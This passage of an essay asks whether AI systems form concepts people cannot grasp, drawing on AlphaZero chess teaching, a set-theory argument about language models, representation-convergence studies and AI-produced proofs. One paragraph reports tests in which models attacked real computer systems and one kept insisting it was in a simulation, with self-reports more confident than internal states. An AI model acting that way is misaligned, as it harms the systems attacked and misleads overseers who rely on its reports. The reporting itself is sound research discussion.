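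Three of the four grandmasters had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the other was rated between 2600 and 2700. For each concept, a player tried four puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried four new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which fit 12 puzzles in each test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

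| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

### What the grandmasters learned

One grandmaster's comments are more informative than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to a square it could have reached at once. The first move looks wasted, and the grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the second square. But when the pawn advances to attack the bishop, it leaves a weakness near Black's king. In one continuation, White can exploit this weakness by giving up its queen for less valuable pieces, which would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called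 the bishop move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance would change. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

A grandmaster failed to learn another concept, which involved staying a pawn behind in return for more space, sometimes with the king less safe than usual. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one, because it seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules such as "bring your king to safety" and then give them too much weight. If so, players' training makes some ideas harder to learn, much as habits from Newtonian physics may make relativity harder to learn. The researchers thought more examples might help.

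With only four players, the scores are weak evidence. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, the chance of all four improving would be one in sixteen. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Players could also have improved by learning to guess what AlphaZero would do. But they sometimes mentioned its move in their notes and then played something else, so the scores may underestimate what they had learned.

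The study by Schut and colleagues shows that people can learn at least some ideas that a machine found without human teachers. But they go further than this evidence when they call AlphaZero's knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". They looked only for concepts that fit their system of weights, and they discarded every concept that they couldn't teach to a weaker program. If AlphaZero had an idea that no human could learn, they might well have discarded it before showing it to any grandmaster.

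The ideas that survived also don't seem completely foreign. The researchers found links between them and familiar concepts such as control of space, and much of what was new was AlphaZero's choice of when to ignore the usual rules. A grandmaster learning such ideas is very different from a chimpanzee learning quantum theory. Still, if a machine had concepts we couldn't learn, they might be mixed in with others we could.

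### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether *language models*, programs like ChatGPT that learn mainly by predicting text, use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations*, and they compare the problem with the one facing the scientists in *Solaris*. Their main argument that there is room for such distinctions comes from set theory:

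1. At each point in its calculation, a model is in some internal state, which is a list of numbers. Any distinction, such as whether a text is about Paris, separates the states that have a property from those that don't. So each distinction corresponds to a set of states.
2. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are more sets of states than any numbered list could contain.
3. A human description is a finite string of symbols, whether in words, equations or computer code. All such strings would fit in a numbered list.
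4. So there are distinctions that no human description can express.

The second step is Cantor's. Suppose each description in a numbered list is paired with a different state. We can then define a new set that includes each of these states exactly when the paired description leaves it out. The new set differs from each description on at least one state, so it isn't on the list.

The mathematics is correct, but it depends on an idealisation. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of states. A model with *N* states has 2*ᴺ* distinctions, and in principle someone could describe any of them by listing the states it includes. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that the problem for real models is the length of the descriptions. Nobody could write out a typical distinction, but it has no pattern to understand, just as a typical rule for sorting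 pictures on a ten-by-ten grid has none.

The argument also applies to human brains, which Pierucci and colleagues don't discuss. If the voltages in brain cells vary continuously, a brain has infinitely many possible states, and no description can express some of the distinctions between them. But a glass of water would have indescribable distinctions too, so having them doesn't show that people think with concepts that people can't grasp.

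A more serious problem is that a model is a finite program, so any distinction it uses is one that a finite program can make. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a form of description, so no model could use the distinctions that Cantor's argument leaves without a description. Reading billions of numbers in a program wouldn't give anyone a concept, but that is a problem about understanding, which counting sets can't settle.

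Pierucci and colleagues don't claim to have found a xeno-representation. They say most possible distinctions are arbitrary or noise, and they call it "an empirical question" whether trained models use any that lie outside human concepts.

### How would anyone find an alien concept?

Pierucci and colleagues propose starting with a pattern inside a model that recurs in many contexts, instead of starting with human labels. Researchers would then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes consistently. If it does, and every attempt to say what the pattern means fails, the pattern would be a candidate for a concept that people can't understand.

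All their examples are imaginary. One is the point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which exists because a model can represent each as a list of numbers. People have no idea what that point would mean, but the same is true of the average of any two telephone numbers. The point would matter only if the model used it for something.

A better example is a pattern in a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that ends unexpectedly, an exception to a legal rule, a late step that changes a program's result, and a picture whose main object turns out to be part of the background. People might call this "a broken expectation", but the model's category could be more precise. A person might still grasp it after seeing enough examples, as the grandmasters did, even if nobody had a word for it or could define it.

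This is also a problem for the definition, because people might later develop a concept for a pattern that no human concept fits today. Nobody in 1800, for example, had an adequate concept of a gene. Deutsch denies only that there are concepts people could never acquire, and failing to label a pattern doesn't show that people could never acquire a concept for it. Pierucci and colleagues seem to agree, because they don't want to call unfamiliar patterns permanently unknowable and hope that people will eventually understand some.

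Researchers have found patterns in language models for refusal, sentiment, location and many other familiar concepts. This is only limited evidence that the models think much as we do, because researchers usually choose a human concept first and then look for it, so they would tend to miss anything else. Language models also learn mostly from human writing, which helps explain why they have familiar concepts. An alien wouldn't have learned from our writing, so we should expect its concepts to overlap with ours less.

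A model's answers about what it is thinking can be misleading. Pierucci and colleagues describe an investigation by the AI company Anthropic into tests in which its models, told they were working in a simulation, attacked real computer systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic later warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Weak evidence also suggested that some models' statements were more confident than their internal states. These findings suggest that a conversation with an alien might tell us less than we hoped about how it thinks, though they aren't evidence of an alien concept.

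Machines can also develop their own codes. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues in which programs learned to cooperate by exchanging signals. The programs did their task almost perfectly, but people found the signals hard to interpret. The researchers knew the task and could repeat the experiment as often as they liked, while people trying to interpret a message from another planet would have neither advantage.

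### Do different networks arrive at the same picture of the world?

If unrelated minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, aliens may be easier to understand than the *Solaris* ocean. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on one shared model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato, who believed that a deeper reality lies behind what we see.

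In one test, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures to compare a network that learned from images with a network that learned from text. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the text network, then counted how many of the ten matched. Unrelated networks would agree about 1 per cent of the time by chance. They found that agreement increased as the language models became more capable.

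They reported similar results for measures that compare the whole arrangement of pictures and captions, not just the nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of the networks had inflated these results. Larger networks represent each item with more numbers, which raises the overall score even for unrelated networks. They also have more layers, which increases the chance of a lucky match, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

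Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counting only agreement above the level that shuffled captions could easily produce. The correction lowered the correlation between one overall measure of agreement and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which items were close to each other, but not about the distances between them, much as a map of the London Underground shows which stations are next to each other but not how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student.

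The weaker claim may not be final. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last. They conclude that convergence on an overall picture "remains open".

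Even agreement about neighbours depends on the test. Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that it collapses when researchers use many more pictures but still count only the ten nearest. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the change of scale. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a poodle might be other dogs, while among a million they might all be poodles in the same pose. Two networks that agree on which pictures show dogs could easily disagree on which poses are most alike. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, agreement stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

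This research gives some support to Minsky's view that different minds will find many of the same ideas. But people took the photographs, wrote the captions and designed the networks, so the networks are hardly independent of human minds. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that two networks could converge on a distinction that no human understands. Aliens and our machines might therefore share ideas that we don't understand.

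### Mathematics by machine

In mathematics, AI systems have begun to produce results that people had failed to find. One concerns a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place a given number of points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Four points can have at most five such pairs, arranged as two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Pierucci and colleagues report that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture without human help. Outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, then checked and analysed the argument. So people can follow at least one important proof they hadn't been able to find.

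In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a much more famous problem, which asks whether a smooth flow must always stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the answer, called the problem "apparently settled" but had not completed its formal evaluation. About ten thousand AI agents had worked on the problem and exchanged millions of messages. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step.

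A check in Lean gives good reason to believe that a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to make sure that the conclusion, as written in Lean, is what they meant to prove. Like the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, the check doesn't show why the result is true. But a Lean proof may contain a good idea that mathematicians could extract and explain in a few pages, whereas a list of a trillion cases may contain no such idea.

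In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A mathematician who needed a month to understand each one would take about sixty years to read them all, but 722 mathematicians could divide them up and finish in a month. Such a backlog shows that machines can write faster than people can read, which Deutsch has no reason to deny. The manuscripts would count against his view only if some of the proofs had an explanation that mathematicians still couldn't grasp after years of trying, with all the help that machines could give them.

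Pierucci and colleagues worry that people will increasingly be able to check results before they understand them. They compare this with *Roadside Picnic*, a novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky in which people can use some of the objects left behind by alien visitors but don't know how they work or what they were for. A proof is less mysterious than those objects, because we can inspect all its steps and we know what it is meant to show.

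We know this because people chose the problems. Erdős's question is simple enough to explain to a child, and physicists have used the Navier–Stokes equations since the nineteenth century. Artiles and colleagues have tried to generate research ideas that scientists would be unlikely to think of, but people can understand these ideas once they see them. So none of this work tests Wolpert's suspicion that there are questions we couldn't ask. A harder case for Deutsch would be a machine that chose and solved a problem it could never get a mathematician to understand.
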